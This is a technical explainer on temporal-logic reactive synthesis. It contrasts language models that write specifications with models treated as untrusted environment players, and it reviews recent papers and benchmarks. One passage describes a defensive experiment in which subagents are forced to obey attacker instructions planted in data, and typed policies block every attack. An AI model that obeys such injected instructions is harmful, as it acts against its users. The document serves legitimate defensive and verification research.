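# Language models as writers of temporal-logic specifications and as uncontrolled players: why the guarantees differ

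## Temporal logic, reactive synthesis and the two players

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for describing how a system should behave over time. Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a program from such a description. An engineer specifies what must never happen and what must keep happening, and an algorithm either returns a program that provably complies whatever its surroundings do or reports that no such program exists. Hardware designers have applied the technique to bus controllers, and roboticists have applied it to the supervisory logic that picks a robot's next action.

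A language model can be a *specification author*, which translates a person's request into the formula before the algorithm runs, or an *environment player*, which acts while the finished system is running and is one of the things the synthesized program must handle. Both roles can come with a mathematical proof, and the two proofs can look nearly identical, down to the same formula. What each proof covers depends on which player controls which variables in a two-player game. The game predates language models by decades and is easier to learn without them.

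### Traces and formulas

Temporal logic starts with atomic propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at any moment. Two are enough to describe a robot that has to get into a corridor through a door: *open* (the door is open) and *enter* (the robot enters). Time runs in discrete steps, and a *trace* is the infinite sequence of sets of propositions true at each step, such as ∅, {open}, {open, enter}, ∅ and so on. Traces are infinite because systems such as lift controllers and bus arbiters have no planned last step. Tasks that do end can be described with a finite-trace variant, which *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (Zhu and De Giacomo, 2022) uses for agents that must eventually stop.

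An LTL formula picks out some traces and rules out the rest. Besides the ordinary connectives (∧ for "and", ¬ for "not", → for "implies") it has operators that look forward along the trace. In the definitions of Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, they work like this at any given step:

- X p, "next": p holds at the following step.
- p U q, "until": q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that one.
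- F p, "eventually": p holds now or at some later step. This is shorthand for *true* U p.
- G p, "always": p holds now and at every later step. This is shorthand for ¬F¬p.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step.

Nearly everything below uses the combination GF p. It means that at every step, p holds then or at some later step, so p happens infinitely often. There is no limit on the waiting time. A door that opens at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on satisfies GF open, even though the waits keep growing. Swapping the letters gives the much stronger formula FG open, which means that from some point on the door never closes.

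Most formulas like these express one of two kinds of property, though some mix the two. A *safety* property forbids something bad. Bloem and colleagues define it as a property that any violating trace violates irreparably after finitely many steps. G(enter → open), "never enter unless the door is open", is a safety property because a single entry through a closed door violates it permanently. A *liveness* property demands something good, and no finite beginning of a trace can rule it out. GF enter is a liveness property because a robot that has stood still for a million steps could still go on to enter infinitely often. An observer can therefore detect a safety violation at a definite moment but can never detect a liveness violation just by watching.

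### The game

LTL does not distinguish a proposition that the program makes true from one that the weather makes true. The distinction matters for most programs because they are what Abadi and Lamport call open systems in *Open Systems in TLA* (1994), systems that interact with an environment that neither they nor their implementors control. Abadi and Lamport add that no system will behave as intended if its environment is hostile enough, so anyone specifying an open system has to specify its environment too.

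Synthesis builds this in by splitting the variables. The *controlled* variables, or outputs, are those the synthesized system sets. The *uncontrolled* variables, or inputs, are those that anything else sets, be it a door, a user, the wind or another program. All these other things together make up a single player, the environment. Play then goes in rounds:

1. The environment picks values for all the uncontrolled variables.
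2. The system sees that choice and picks values for all the controlled ones.
3. The combined snapshot becomes the next step of the trace, and the next round begins.

The system wins if the resulting infinite trace satisfies the formula φ. Otherwise the environment wins.

A *strategy* for the system is a rule that fixes its output for every possible history of inputs, the current one included. If I is the set of uncontrolled variables and O the set of controlled ones, Zhu and De Giacomo write it as a function σ: (2^I)⁺ → 2^O, from nonempty finite sequences of input snapshots to an output snapshot. The strategy is winning if every trace that can arise from it satisfies φ. A specification is *realizable* if a winning strategy exists. Written out, that is

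there is a strategy σ such that, for every infinite sequence of inputs u, the trace of σ played against u satisfies φ.

This is a worst-case guarantee. It involves no probabilities and does not assume that the environment is malicious, since "adversarial" is just shorthand for "for every".

*Satisfiability*, a related notion, requires only that some trace satisfy φ. Researchers took a while to distinguish it from realizability. Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem for circuits in the 1960s, and in 1969 Michael Rabin solved it with automata on infinite trees, while Büchi and Landweber solved it with infinite games. But when Pierre Wolper and Allen Emerson studied synthesis from temporal logic around 1981, both concluded that a specification is realizable exactly when it is satisfiable. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, recounts this history and notes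 that the resulting programs are acceptable only where the environment fully cooperates. A satisfiable but unrealizable specification can require what Pnueli calls clairvoyance. For example, suppose the specification is G(g ↔ X r), where the system sets g and the environment sets r. Many traces satisfy it, but to guarantee it the system would have to know the next input before the environment has chosen it.

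At the end of the decade, Pnueli and his student Roni Rosner corrected this, as did Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, independently, in *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems* (1989). Abadi and colleagues trace the problem to specifications that constrain a part of the universe the implementor does not control. For a safety property, this is easy to test in principle by looking for a sequence of events in which the environment alone makes the bad thing happen. Liveness is harder, so they treat the specification as an infinite game between the system and its environment. Using a theorem of Donald Martin's, they show that one of the two players has a winning strategy for practically any specification one would write down. So if such a specification is unrealizable, a single deterministic environment defeats every possible system, even one built by someone who knew in advance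 exactly how that environment works.

Having the system and environment alternate moves is a modelling decision. In the 1989 paper the environment may act at any time, and under those rules even "this register eventually equals 1" is unrealizable, because an environment that never pauses can keep the system from ever getting a turn. Strict rounds suit synchronous hardware and controllers that run in a fixed loop, but using them elsewhere requires justification.

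### What synthesis returns

A strategy, as defined, gives one output for each of infinitely many histories. Synthesis is practical because this infinite version is never needed. If any controller for an LTL formula exists, then one with finite memory exists, according to the manual page of Spot's *ltlsynt*, a current synthesis tool. The tool can return that controller as a Mealy machine, a device with finitely many internal states that at each step reads the inputs, emits outputs and moves to its next state. Bloem and colleagues also require a controller to be *complete*, which means that it has a response to every input at every step and so cannot win by failing to respond.

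In verification, a model checker takes a finished system and a formula and searches for a run of the system that violates the formula. In synthesis, a tool takes the formula and the split of the variables and must construct the system. Pnueli compares the difference to square roots, where checking that y² = x takes one multiplication but computing y from x takes an algorithm. Abadi and colleagues point out that engineers can verify an abstract design that no implementation could match, because the design implicitly restricts the environment. Whatever the implementers then build is a different system, so the verification does not apply to it.

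### GR(1): a fragment that scales

Pnueli and Rosner also showed that deciding realizability for full LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Pnueli traces one exponential to translating the formula into an automaton that recognizes the traces that satisfy it, and the other to making that automaton deterministic. He recalls that the result discouraged research on synthesis for a long time.

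The way out was to restrict the formulas. The most widely used restriction is Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). A GR(1) specification is an implication from *assumptions* about the environment to *guarantees* by the system, and both sides have the same three parts:

(θₑ ∧ G ρₑ ∧ GF J₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₘ) → (θₛ ∧ G ρₛ ∧ GF K₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Kₙ)

Here θ is a condition on the initial state, and ρ is a safety condition on each step and the one after it. The J's and K's are conditions that must come true again and again. None of these conditions contains a temporal operator, except that ρ may refer to the next step. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Realizability Is Not Enough* that, in the synthesis tool they use on robots, ρₑ may restrict the environment's next values but not the system's, while ρₛ may restrict both. This is because the environment moves first at each step and cannot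 react to an output the system has not yet chosen.

For example, in Bloem and colleagues' lift controller, the environment sets one button per floor and the controller sets the lift's position.

| Part | Assumptions (buttons) | Guarantees (lift) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | No button is on | The lift is at the first floor |
| Safety | A request stays on until the lift arrives, then goes off | The lift is at one floor at a time, moves at most one floor per step, and goes up only if some button is on |
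| Again and again | None | For each floor, either its button is off or the lift is there; also, either some button is on or the lift is at the first floor |

The last row, "infinitely often the button is off or the lift is there", requires the lift to serve every call, because a request cannot lapse on its own. This specification is realizable.

Whether a specification is realizable often depends on its assumptions about the environment. Pnueli's slides describe an arbiter that grants a shared resource to one client at a time. Its specification is unrealizable because nothing obliges a client to release the resource. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (Maderbacher and Bloem, 2025) describes a robot that shuttles along a track in gusts of wind strong enough to cancel its own movement. The robot can keep reaching both ends only on the assumption that the wind blows from each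 side again and again.

The algorithm for solving a GR(1) game repeats one operation in three nested loops. Given a set S of states, the operation finds every state from which the system can force play into S in one step, meaning that for every input the assumptions allow, some permitted output leads into S. The innermost loop finds states where the system can either make progress or stay forever among states where one particular J is false. The middle loop ensures that progress towards the current K takes finitely many steps. The outer loop ensures that after reaching one K, the system can still reach the next, in an endless cycle. The resulting controller needs no memory beyond the variables themselves and a counter for which K it is pursuing.

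With m recurring assumptions, n recurring guarantees and N states, Bloem and colleagues bound the work at O(mnN²) of these one-step operations. The bound is polynomial in N, but N counts every combination of values the variables can take, so it grows exponentially with the number of variables. Thirty true-or-false variables give 2³⁰ states, about a billion, and a thirty-first doubles that. Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) note the same limitation in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* when they call GR(1) synthesis polynomial. Going from a double exponential to a single one is still a very large improvement, and tools lessen the effect of the remaining exponential by handling whole sets of states in compressed form. Bloem and colleagues used this method to synthesize an arbiter for AMBA, an industrial bus standard.

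The tradeoff is that GR(1) is less expressive. It allows only one implication between recurring conditions, so it generally cannot express a list of separate requirements such as "if p₁ recurs then q₁ recurs, and if p₂ recurs then q₂ recurs". Other common requirements can be expressed after a little rewriting. For example, "every request eventually gets an answer" becomes "again and again, no request is pending", with an extra variable to track pending requests.

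Read as plain logic, the implication from assumptions to guarantees is true whenever an assumption is false, and a controller can exploit that. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, the environment must keep x on and must make x equal to y again and again. The system must keep y equal to x and must switch y off again and again. These two guarantees conflict as long as x stays on, yet the specification is realizable under the plain reading. The system can set y to the opposite of x at every step, which breaks its own safety guarantee but also prevents x from ever equalling y, so the assumption fails and the implication holds. Bloem and colleagues therefore prefer a *strict* reading, under which the system must respect its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has respected its initial and safety assumptions. The example is then unrealizable, as it should be. Even under the strict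 reading, a controller can avoid its recurring guarantees by blocking a recurring assumption, which is one of several ways a guarantee can lapse when assumptions fail.

### A door, solved by hand

Back to the corridor. The robot may enter only when the door is open, and it should keep entering provided the door keeps opening:

φ = GF open → (G(enter → open) ∧ GF enter)

The door sets *open*, the controller sets *enter*, and the door moves first in each round. The GR(1) specification has one recurring assumption, one safety guarantee and one recurring guarantee, and its other parts are empty.

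Two variables give four states. The safety guarantee rules out {enter}, where the robot enters while the door is closed, leaving ∅, {open} and {open, enter}. From each of these, the controller can avoid the bad state by leaving *enter* false whenever the door is closed. Whenever the door is open, the controller can move straight to {open, enter}. If the door is closed, play moves to ∅ and the controller has the same options in the next round. So either the controller reaches an entry or *open* stays false forever, in which case the assumption fails. This holds from all three states, so the controller can force *enter* to recur whenever the assumption holds, and it wins from all three.

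The resulting strategy is *enter exactly when open*, and it satisfies φ for any sequence of door moves. Since *enter* and *open* have the same value at every step, *enter → open* always holds, which meets the safety guarantee. If the door opens infinitely often, the robot also enters infinitely often, so the right-hand side of φ is true. If the door opens only finitely often, GF open is false and the implication holds trivially. The controller is a Mealy machine with a single internal state.

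The argument doesn't depend on how the value of *open* is chosen, so it holds whether a motion sensor, a porter or a language model controls the door.

A controller that enters at every hundredth opening also satisfies φ, and a synthesis tool could return that strategy, since the formula doesn't distinguish between winning strategies. But no winning strategy ever enters through a closed door, even under the plain reading of the arrow. If a controller did so once, the door could stay open from then on, which would satisfy the assumption. The controller would then lose because it had already broken the safety guarantee.

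Small changes to the problem can make it unwinnable. Without the assumption, the specification is G(enter → open) ∧ GF enter, and the door can stay closed forever. The robot then violates the first part if it enters and the second if it never does. The formula is still satisfiable, because it holds when the door is always open and the robot always enters, but no controller can bring that about alone.

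If φ and the split of the variables stay the same but the controller moves first, committing to *enter* before it sees the door, then the door has a winning strategy. It stays open until the controller first commits to entering, closes for that one round, and stays open ever after. The controller either never enters, which violates GF enter, or makes its first entry through a closed door. In both cases the door is open infinitely often, so the assumption holds and the controller loses.

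## How to tell whether a model writes the formula or makes the moves

In the corridor game, a person could tell a language model "keep going through the door, but only when it's open", and the model could write the formula φ. The model could instead operate the door. Its role depends on where its output ends up. The model is a specification author if its output becomes part of the formula before anyone solves the game. It is an environment player if its output becomes part of the trace while the system runs and the trusted part of the system doesn't choose that output.

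### The two claims in symbols

Let M be the model, r a person's request, σ the controller's strategy and u an infinite sequence of inputs. When a model makes some of the moves, u splits into m, the sequence of model outputs, and w, the values that the rest of the world sets. With ∃ for "there is", ∀ for "for every" and ⊨ for "satisfies", the two guarantees are:

- Specification author: φ̂ = M(r), and ∃σ ∀u: trace(σ, u) ⊨ φ̂
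- Environment player: ∃σ ∀m ∀w: trace(σ, m, w) ⊨ φ

When the model writes the formula, it appears in the claim only as part of how the pipeline obtained φ̂. Deleting "φ̂ = M(r)" still leaves a complete theorem about a formula of unknown origin. If the model makes the moves instead, the theorem itself includes the condition "for every sequence of model outputs". These sequences include ones that no real model would produce, so the proof needs no facts about the model's training or accuracy.

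When a model writes the formula, a sound synthesis tool returns a correct controller for any formula it manages to solve, but the controller is only guaranteed to satisfy what the model wrote. Suppose the model gets an arrow backwards and writes G(open → enter) instead of G(enter → open). A controller that enters at every step, even when the door is closed, satisfies that formula, and the proof that it does so is valid. When the model makes the moves instead, the guarantee concerns a formula φ that stays the same however badly the model behaves.

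### Translators, labellers and planners

*NL2RCtrl* (2026) is a clear case of a model writing the specification. The model translates natural-language requirements into temporal logic, and the framework then either synthesizes a controller or abstains, so the translation is finished before any controller runs.

In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026) also use a model as a translator, but it turns each command to a four-legged robot into an action at every timestep, under a formula they fixed beforehand, so its translations are moves. A model's role therefore doesn't depend on whether its work is called translation or on when it runs. A model that rewrites a robot's mission while the robot is moving is still a specification author if a tool then solves a new game for the new formula.

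Labelling is harder to classify. When the evidence is text, a model may read it and decide which propositions, such as *open*, are true, like the labeller in *MENTOR* (2026). Its output enters the trace, so it is an environment player, and a proof can cover every sequence of labels it might produce. But *open* in that proof only means "the model labelled the door as open". If the label is wrong, the robot can walk into a closed door while the trace satisfies φ. A guarantee about the door itself also needs the premise that the labels are accurate, which covering every possible model output does not establish.

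Whole plans are the hardest to classify. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions, which a system can check against a formula before, during or after execution. In *CommandSwarm* (2026), a model turns a spoken command into a complete behaviour tree, a branching program for a swarm of robots. Before the robots receive the tree, a parser checks its structure against a closed list of permitted operations, but not against a temporal formula. The plan isn't part of the formula, but it does shape the trace, though only after the check and all at once.

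Whether the model counts as an environment player depends on what the theorem is about. A proof about one accepted plan doesn't involve the model, because the plan replaces σ. A proof about the checker covers everything it will ever accept, so it has to hold for every plan the model might submit. In that proof the model is an environment player whose moves are very long proposals.

### Natural Synthesis: a model that solves the game

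*Natural Synthesis* (2026) appears to give the model both roles. In its main experiment, a reasoning model receives a finished temporal-logic specification and must write a winning strategy for whichever player has one. If the specification is realizable, the model should write a circuit that satisfies it, using the hardware language Verilog. If not, the prompt tells the model to swap inputs and outputs and write an environment strategy that violates the specification whatever the system does.

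In the door game where the controller moves first, such a module would take *enter* as input, set *open* as output, and play the door's winning strategy.

A model checker then tests the module. For a circuit C, it tries to prove ∀u: trace(C, u) ⊨ φ. For an environment strategy E, it tries to prove ∀v: trace(E, v) ⊨ ¬φ, where v is any sequence of system outputs. If the proof fails because the module is wrong, the checker produces a counterexample, which is a run on which the module loses. The language model then receives that run with an instruction to repair its work. A wrong verdict on realizability can't pass this check, because the two players can't both have winning strategies.

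In this experiment, the model does the job of the synthesis algorithm, which is to find the strategy σ in ∃σ or an opponent's strategy that shows no such σ exists. It is not the specification's author, because φ came from the benchmark. It is also not an environment player, even when it writes a module named "environment", because it writes one fixed piece of hardware before anything runs. The theorem is about that hardware, so the proof would be equally good if a student or a random text generator had written the same module.

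The benchmark was the 1,586 specifications in the LTL track of the 2025 reactive synthesis competition, with comments and names that might hint at the answer removed. The competition allowed each tool an hour and 160 GB of memory per specification. The models had up to two rounds of repair, and the checker had ten minutes per attempt.

| Solver | Solved at first attempt | After one repair | After two repairs |
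|---|---|---|---|
| SemML (competition runner-up) | 1,295 | – | – |
| ltlsynt (competition winner) | 1,297 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |

GPT-5.5 ended up solving 92% of the specifications, compared with 82% for the winning tool. Of the 1,392 it solved at the first attempt, 752 were unrealizable, so more than half of those correct answers were environment strategies. Most of its success depended on reasoning, since it solved 123 specifications with reasoning switched off. The model totals are lower bounds because the checker ran out of time on a significant fraction of the unsolved cases.

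An earlier comparison favoured the tools. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) gave GPT-5 one attempt at each of the 433 specifications marked as realizable, at medium reasoning effort and without counterexamples. GPT-5 solved 229 (53%), and ltlsynt produced solutions for 396. *Natural Synthesis* lists the GPT-5 result as 229 out of 1,586, which makes it look much worse than it was because the total includes specifications GPT-5 never attempted.

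A further experiment in *Natural Synthesis* starts from natural language, and there the model does write specifications. The team wrote descriptions of 57 of the competition's specifications, each at the largest size in the benchmark. One describes a detector that must signal once all 27 of its clients have reported in. The specifications are hard even in formal form. The best tools solve 19 of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solves an average of 38.3 over three runs. Working from the descriptions, Gemini either wrote a formula and then a circuit for it, or wrote the circuit directly.

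When the circuits were produced from a formula, an average of 33.7 per run were proved to satisfy φ̂, the formula Gemini had written, and 30.0 were proved to satisfy the team's own formula, which stands in for the intended specification φ*. Only 25.7 were proved to satisfy both, so about eight circuits per run had a proof for φ̂ but none for φ*. Some of the missing proofs may only reflect timeouts, but a user who has only the description couldn't tell these eight from the rest, because φ̂ is the only formula they could check against.

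Generating the circuit directly worked about equally well, with 31.7 correct when checked against the team's formula. This doesn't remove the problem, because a user would still need a formula to check the circuit.

Comparing the formulas directly showed whether Gemini's matched the team's for only 18 of 57 on average, with 9.3 equivalent and 8.7 not. Another 12.7 still had syntax errors after three attempts, and the equivalence check timed out on the other 26.3. Even a formula proven to differ from the team's isn't always wrong, because an ambiguous description can have more than one fair reading.

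### Proofs that hold for an arbitrary model

Three other works from 2026 do universally quantify over the model's outputs. They show what the quantifier can range over and what conditions apply, although none of them synthesizes a controller from LTL.

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, let an agent act only by writing programs in a typed language. A typechecker checks each program before it runs and rejects any that breaks the policy. In one example, the types ensure that every entry an agent adds to a bibliography comes from a trusted database. They prove that any property the type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents. The proof treats the language model as an "arbitrary computable oracle function" that takes a prompt, a set of available definitions and a limit on nested agent calls, and returns a program.

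The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that consults the oracle, typechecks the returned program and runs it only if the check succeeds. The returned program may contain agent calls of its own, so the replacement proceeds by induction on the depth of nesting. The result is an ordinary well-typed program that makes exactly the same tool calls, so the language's existing guarantee applies to it. The proof covers every oracle that is a function from prompts to programs, but a function always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and language models don't. Zhou and colleagues leave that randomness out of their formal model and argue that it makes no difference to the properties they study.

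They also ran an experiment that comes close to testing the quantifier. Whenever a subagent read data containing an attacker's instruction, they forced it to carry out the instruction, so the outcome no longer depended on the model's judgment. With the policies on, all 735 attacks failed for each of four models, after the researchers reviewed 29 runs that the benchmark had scored wrongly. With the policies off, between 114 and 310 attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The policies also reduced the number of completed tasks, for example from 523 to 351 with Claude Opus 4.7.

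*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) includes randomness in its formal model. It defines a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, in which programs hold conversations with a language model and every value carries a label such as "secret" or "untrusted". The main theorem is that if two starting points differ only in data an observer isn't allowed to see, the observer can't tell the resulting distributions of outputs apart, except through differences in whether the program finishes. This holds for every program in the language, including programs that run code the language model has just written.

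In that theorem the model is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response, given the conversation so far. The theorem holds for every such rule, so it is a worst-case guarantee about the model even though it involves probabilities. It needs no assumption about the parser that turns responses into code. It does assume that responses depend only on the conversation, so it does not cover a model that could learn a secret by some other route. Garby and colleagues checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean, and the interpreter that the proofs describe is the same program that calls the live model. The proofs treat the live model as one of these rules.

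*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) has the result closest to an LTL guarantee. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts for an agent, with a manifest that declares which capabilities it may use, such as network access. Metere treats the model as an "adversarial non-deterministic oracle" and sends every tool call through a single function whose type accepts only declared capabilities. If that function typechecks and nothing can bypass it, no undeclared call from the model reaches the host system, whatever the model emits. In temporal logic, this would be a simple safety property, G(executed → declared). Metere only sketches the proof, and the result doesn't cover what a skill's own scripts do after a permitted call starts them.

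Metere also makes the stronger claim that no undeclared capability appears anywhere in the session's record, even in a denied request. This can't hold for every model, because any model can request an undeclared capability, and the request is recorded even if the system denies it. A gate can determine which calls go through, but a model's requests are uncontrolled variables, so a worst-case guarantee has to be about the calls that go through.

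Most papers describe a language model as an untrusted component that makes proposals, and few call it "the environment". Rodríguez and Sánchez also reserve "environment" for what their robot's sensors report. Yet their guarantee holds "against any sequence of proposed actions and environment behaviors", which is ∀m ∀w in words. In a synthesis game, anything the trusted part doesn't set belongs to the environment, so the quantifier is a better guide to a model's role than the name a paper gives it. Separate names are still useful when the two sources of moves have different assumptions. For example, the example specifications in *SafeTap* limit how fast the slope under the robot can change between steps, but not what the model may propose.

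## Models that write specifications: what is proved and where errors enter

When a language model writes the specification, the synthesis tool's proof applies to the formula the model wrote, including any mistakes in it. How useful the proof is to the person who made the request depends on how accurately the formula expresses that request.

### From a request to a running controller

English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, separate several steps that earlier papers often ran together. In one of their examples, a warehouse robot must at every moment be delivering a "long chair" to the loading dock, waiting, or looking for a "glass for alcoholic beverage". A pipeline handles this as follows:

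1. A person makes the request in ordinary language.
2. *Lifting* picks out the phrases that stand for propositions and puts placeholders in their place. What remains is that at every moment at least one of p₁, p₂ and p₃ holds.
3. *Translation* turns the lifted sentence into a formula, here G(p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ p₃), where ∨ means "or".
4. *Grounding* ties each placeholder to a condition in the robot's own vocabulary. The long chair has to become deliver(bench, loading_dock), and the glass has to become search(wine_glass).
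5. A synthesis tool builds a controller for the grounded formula.
6. While the robot runs, the labelling step decides which propositions are true at each moment.

Language models do the lifting, translation and grounding. Synthesis is the job of conventional software.

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, built a complete pipeline of this kind. Before any request arrives, their software divides the robot's continuous state space into finitely many cells. When a request comes in, a model writes the formula, a fixed set of rules turns the formula back into English, and the user confirms or rejects the English version. A tool then converts the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. It accepts a trace if reading the trace can take it through certain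 marked states infinitely often. Pairing cells with automaton states gives a larger graph, in which each position records both the robot's location in the state space and its progress on the task. The synthesis algorithm finds the positions from which a controller can keep returning to marked states forever, and derives the controller from that result.

Not every synthesis step involves an opponent. Pan, Chou and Berenson (2023), in *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators*, plan flights for a quadrotor whose next state is a known function of its present state and its controls. The propositions are regions, such as a blue room, that stay where they are. The starting point and the controls then determine the whole flight, so the planner only has to find one that works:

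there is a sequence of controls whose trace satisfies φ̂.

This is the satisfiability question again, restricted to what the quadrotor can do. The problem has no adversary, and the proof doesn't cover a gust of wind or a door that somebody closes.

In reactive synthesis, for instance from GR(1) specifications, the physical world also makes moves, such as lift-button presses and wind on the track, and the proof covers every move the assumptions allow. Bayat and colleagues' pipeline falls in between. Its propositions depend only on the robot's position, but each cell contains many exact positions, so the same command from the same cell can lead to different neighbouring cells. The controller has to succeed whichever one the robot enters. The language model makes no moves in any of these settings, and any opponent is the physical world.

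People tried to spare users from writing temporal logic long before language models could help. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas translated structured English into robot controllers in 2008, but users had to learn a restricted grammar. Neural translators removed that requirement but needed thousands of labelled examples. Pan and colleagues reduced this to at most 12 human annotations by generating formulas, translating them into stilted English and having GPT-3 paraphrase them. Their translator reached 75% accuracy with this method, and 95% on average when trained on full human-labelled datasets.

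Three other systems from 2023 recur in later comparisons. nl2spec breaks a requirement into fragments that a user can correct one at a time. NL2TL uses one model for lifting and another for translation. Lang2LTL grounds commands in previously unseen environments.

### The theorem and the missing implication

Write L(φ) for the set of traces that satisfy φ, and Traces(σ) for the set of traces that controller σ can produce, whatever its surroundings do. If a sound tool returns σ for the written specification φ̂, then

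Traces(σ) ⊆ L(φ̂).

Every closed-loop trace (one produced by the controller and its surroundings running together) satisfies φ̂. For Bayat and colleagues' controllers, this guarantee also assumes that the robot starts in a position from which the controller can win and that the division into cells represents the real system correctly.

The user wants Traces(σ) ⊆ L(φ*), where φ* is the intended specification. This follows if L(φ̂) ⊆ L(φ*), that is, if φ̂ implies φ*. A tool can check the implication by searching for a trace that satisfies φ̂ and violates φ*, but it needs φ* as a formula. Benchmark makers write this formula in advance, but an ordinary user has only the request.

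Reactive specifications usually have the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold". Let φ̂ be Â → Ĝ and let φ* be A* → G*. Two conditions are then enough for φ̂ to imply φ*:

- A* implies Â, so the written assumption is no stronger than the intended one.
- Ĝ implies G*, so the written guarantee is no weaker than the intended one.

To see why, take any trace that satisfies φ̂ and suppose A* holds on it. Then Â holds by the first condition. Since the trace satisfies Â → Ĝ, Ĝ also holds, and so does G* by the second condition. The trace therefore satisfies A* → G*. Because the proof assumes A*, Ĝ needs to imply G* only on traces where A* holds.

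The two conditions go in opposite directions because the specification constrains the controller only when the assumption holds. A stronger assumption fails more often, so it leaves the controller unconstrained more often.

### Small mistakes at the corridor door

The corridor game shows how little it takes to break these conditions. The intended specification is again

φ* = GF open → (G(enter → open) ∧ GF enter).

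Suppose the user mentions that the door is normally open during the day, and the model turns this remark into an assumption:

φ̂ = G open → (G(enter → open) ∧ GF enter).

A controller that enters at every step satisfies this formula. As long as the door stays open, both guarantees hold. When the door first closes, the assumption fails permanently, which makes the formula true, and the robot walks into the door. The strict reading of the arrow doesn't rule out this controller, because the door moves first in each round and has already broken the assumption by the time the controller moves.

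A guarantee can become too weak through the loss of a single letter:

φ̂ = GF open → ((enter → open) ∧ GF enter).

Without the G, the condition *enter → open* applies only to the first step, so a controller that checks the door once and then enters at every step satisfies the formula. If the model had dropped GF enter instead, a tool could return a robot that never moves, or it could return "enter exactly when open", which also satisfies φ*. The implication from φ̂ to φ* is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the controller to satisfy φ*. Without the implication, whether the controller satisfies φ* depends on which winning strategy the tool picks.

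The model can also get the formula right but wrongly declare *open* as an output instead of an input. The tool then assumes the controller sets the door, and may return a controller that makes *open* and *enter* true at every step. Every trace in the proof satisfies φ*, but in the real corridor the controller's *open* is a bit in memory, so the door can be shut when the robot walks into it. Comparing formulas can't reveal this mistake, because an LTL formula doesn't specify which variables are inputs and which are outputs. The tool also no longer gives its usual warning, because even the version without an assumption, which no controller could satisfy when *open* was an input, is now realizable.

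Other mistakes do no harm. If the model leaves out the assumption but keeps the split, the tool reports that no controller exists, and someone rechecks the formula. If the model writes G(enter ↔ open), which is stricter than what the user asked for, the formula implies φ*. The only controller that satisfies it is "enter exactly when open", which is what the user wanted.

Synthesis is more likely to expose a specification that demands too much than one that demands too little. Demanding too much may make the specification unrealizable, which the tool reports to the user. A specification that demands too little is easier to realize than the intended one, so the tool returns a controller and a valid proof. Realizability is therefore weak evidence that a formula captures the goal.

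### How often the formula is right

The accuracies in the table below, all published in 2025 or 2026, range from 15% to 100%, mostly because the tests differ in content.

Bayat and colleagues had software generate random formulas over abstract placeholders, such as prop_1, and kept 897 distinct ones. They added 578 rewritten versions and gave each formula four English wordings, one from fixed rules and three from language models, which made 5,900 formula-sentence pairs. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) supports small open models with retrieved examples and a grammar that blocks malformed output. Its main test has 70 common requirements in various phrasings. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) trains a model with 3 billion parameters on requirements from thirteen domains, including aerospace and medical devices, and each requirement comes with definitions of its propositions.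 *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) presents a translator small enough to run on a robot and compares it with two large cloud models.

In almost all of these tests, a translation counts as correct if it is logically equivalent to the reference formula, meaning that exactly the same traces satisfy both.

| Source | Test data | Translator | Correct |
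|---|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues | 43 templates, placeholders only | NL2TL | 100% |
| English and colleagues | The same templates in three concrete scenarios, end to end | NL2TL with GPT models for lifting and grounding | 46–60% |
| Andresel and colleagues | 70 common requirements | Qwen2.5-14B with grammar and retrieval | 78.6% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | Requirements from 13 domains | Their own model | 27.8% |
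| Quansah and Bonnah | The same requirements | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | 15.4% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Random formulas, placeholders only | Claude Opus 4.7, with examples | 69.0% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Formulas tied to a map of coloured regions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.4% |
| Schön and colleagues | Commands about numbered places and objects | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% |
| Schön and colleagues | Nested formulas from Bayat and colleagues' data | Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% |
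| Schön and colleagues | Commands for a mine rover | Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.2% |

Complexity accounts for part of the spread. For each of five models, Bayat and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a correct translation change with one measure while the others stay the same. The strongest predictor was the size of the formula's Büchi automaton, counted as states plus transitions, which reflects how much the controller must keep track of. An increase of one standard deviation in this size multiplied the odds of success by about 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.63. Larger formulas and deeper nesting of temporal operators also lowered the odds. The length of the English sentence had little effect when the other measures were held fixed, and that effect was statistically significant for only one of the five models.

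This also explains the perfect score at the top of the table. English and colleagues' sentences come from 43 templates, and NL2TL's translation model is a small network fine-tuned for this one task. When Bayat and colleagues gave general-purpose models the requirements from the same benchmark, the best result was 32 of 42 (76%).

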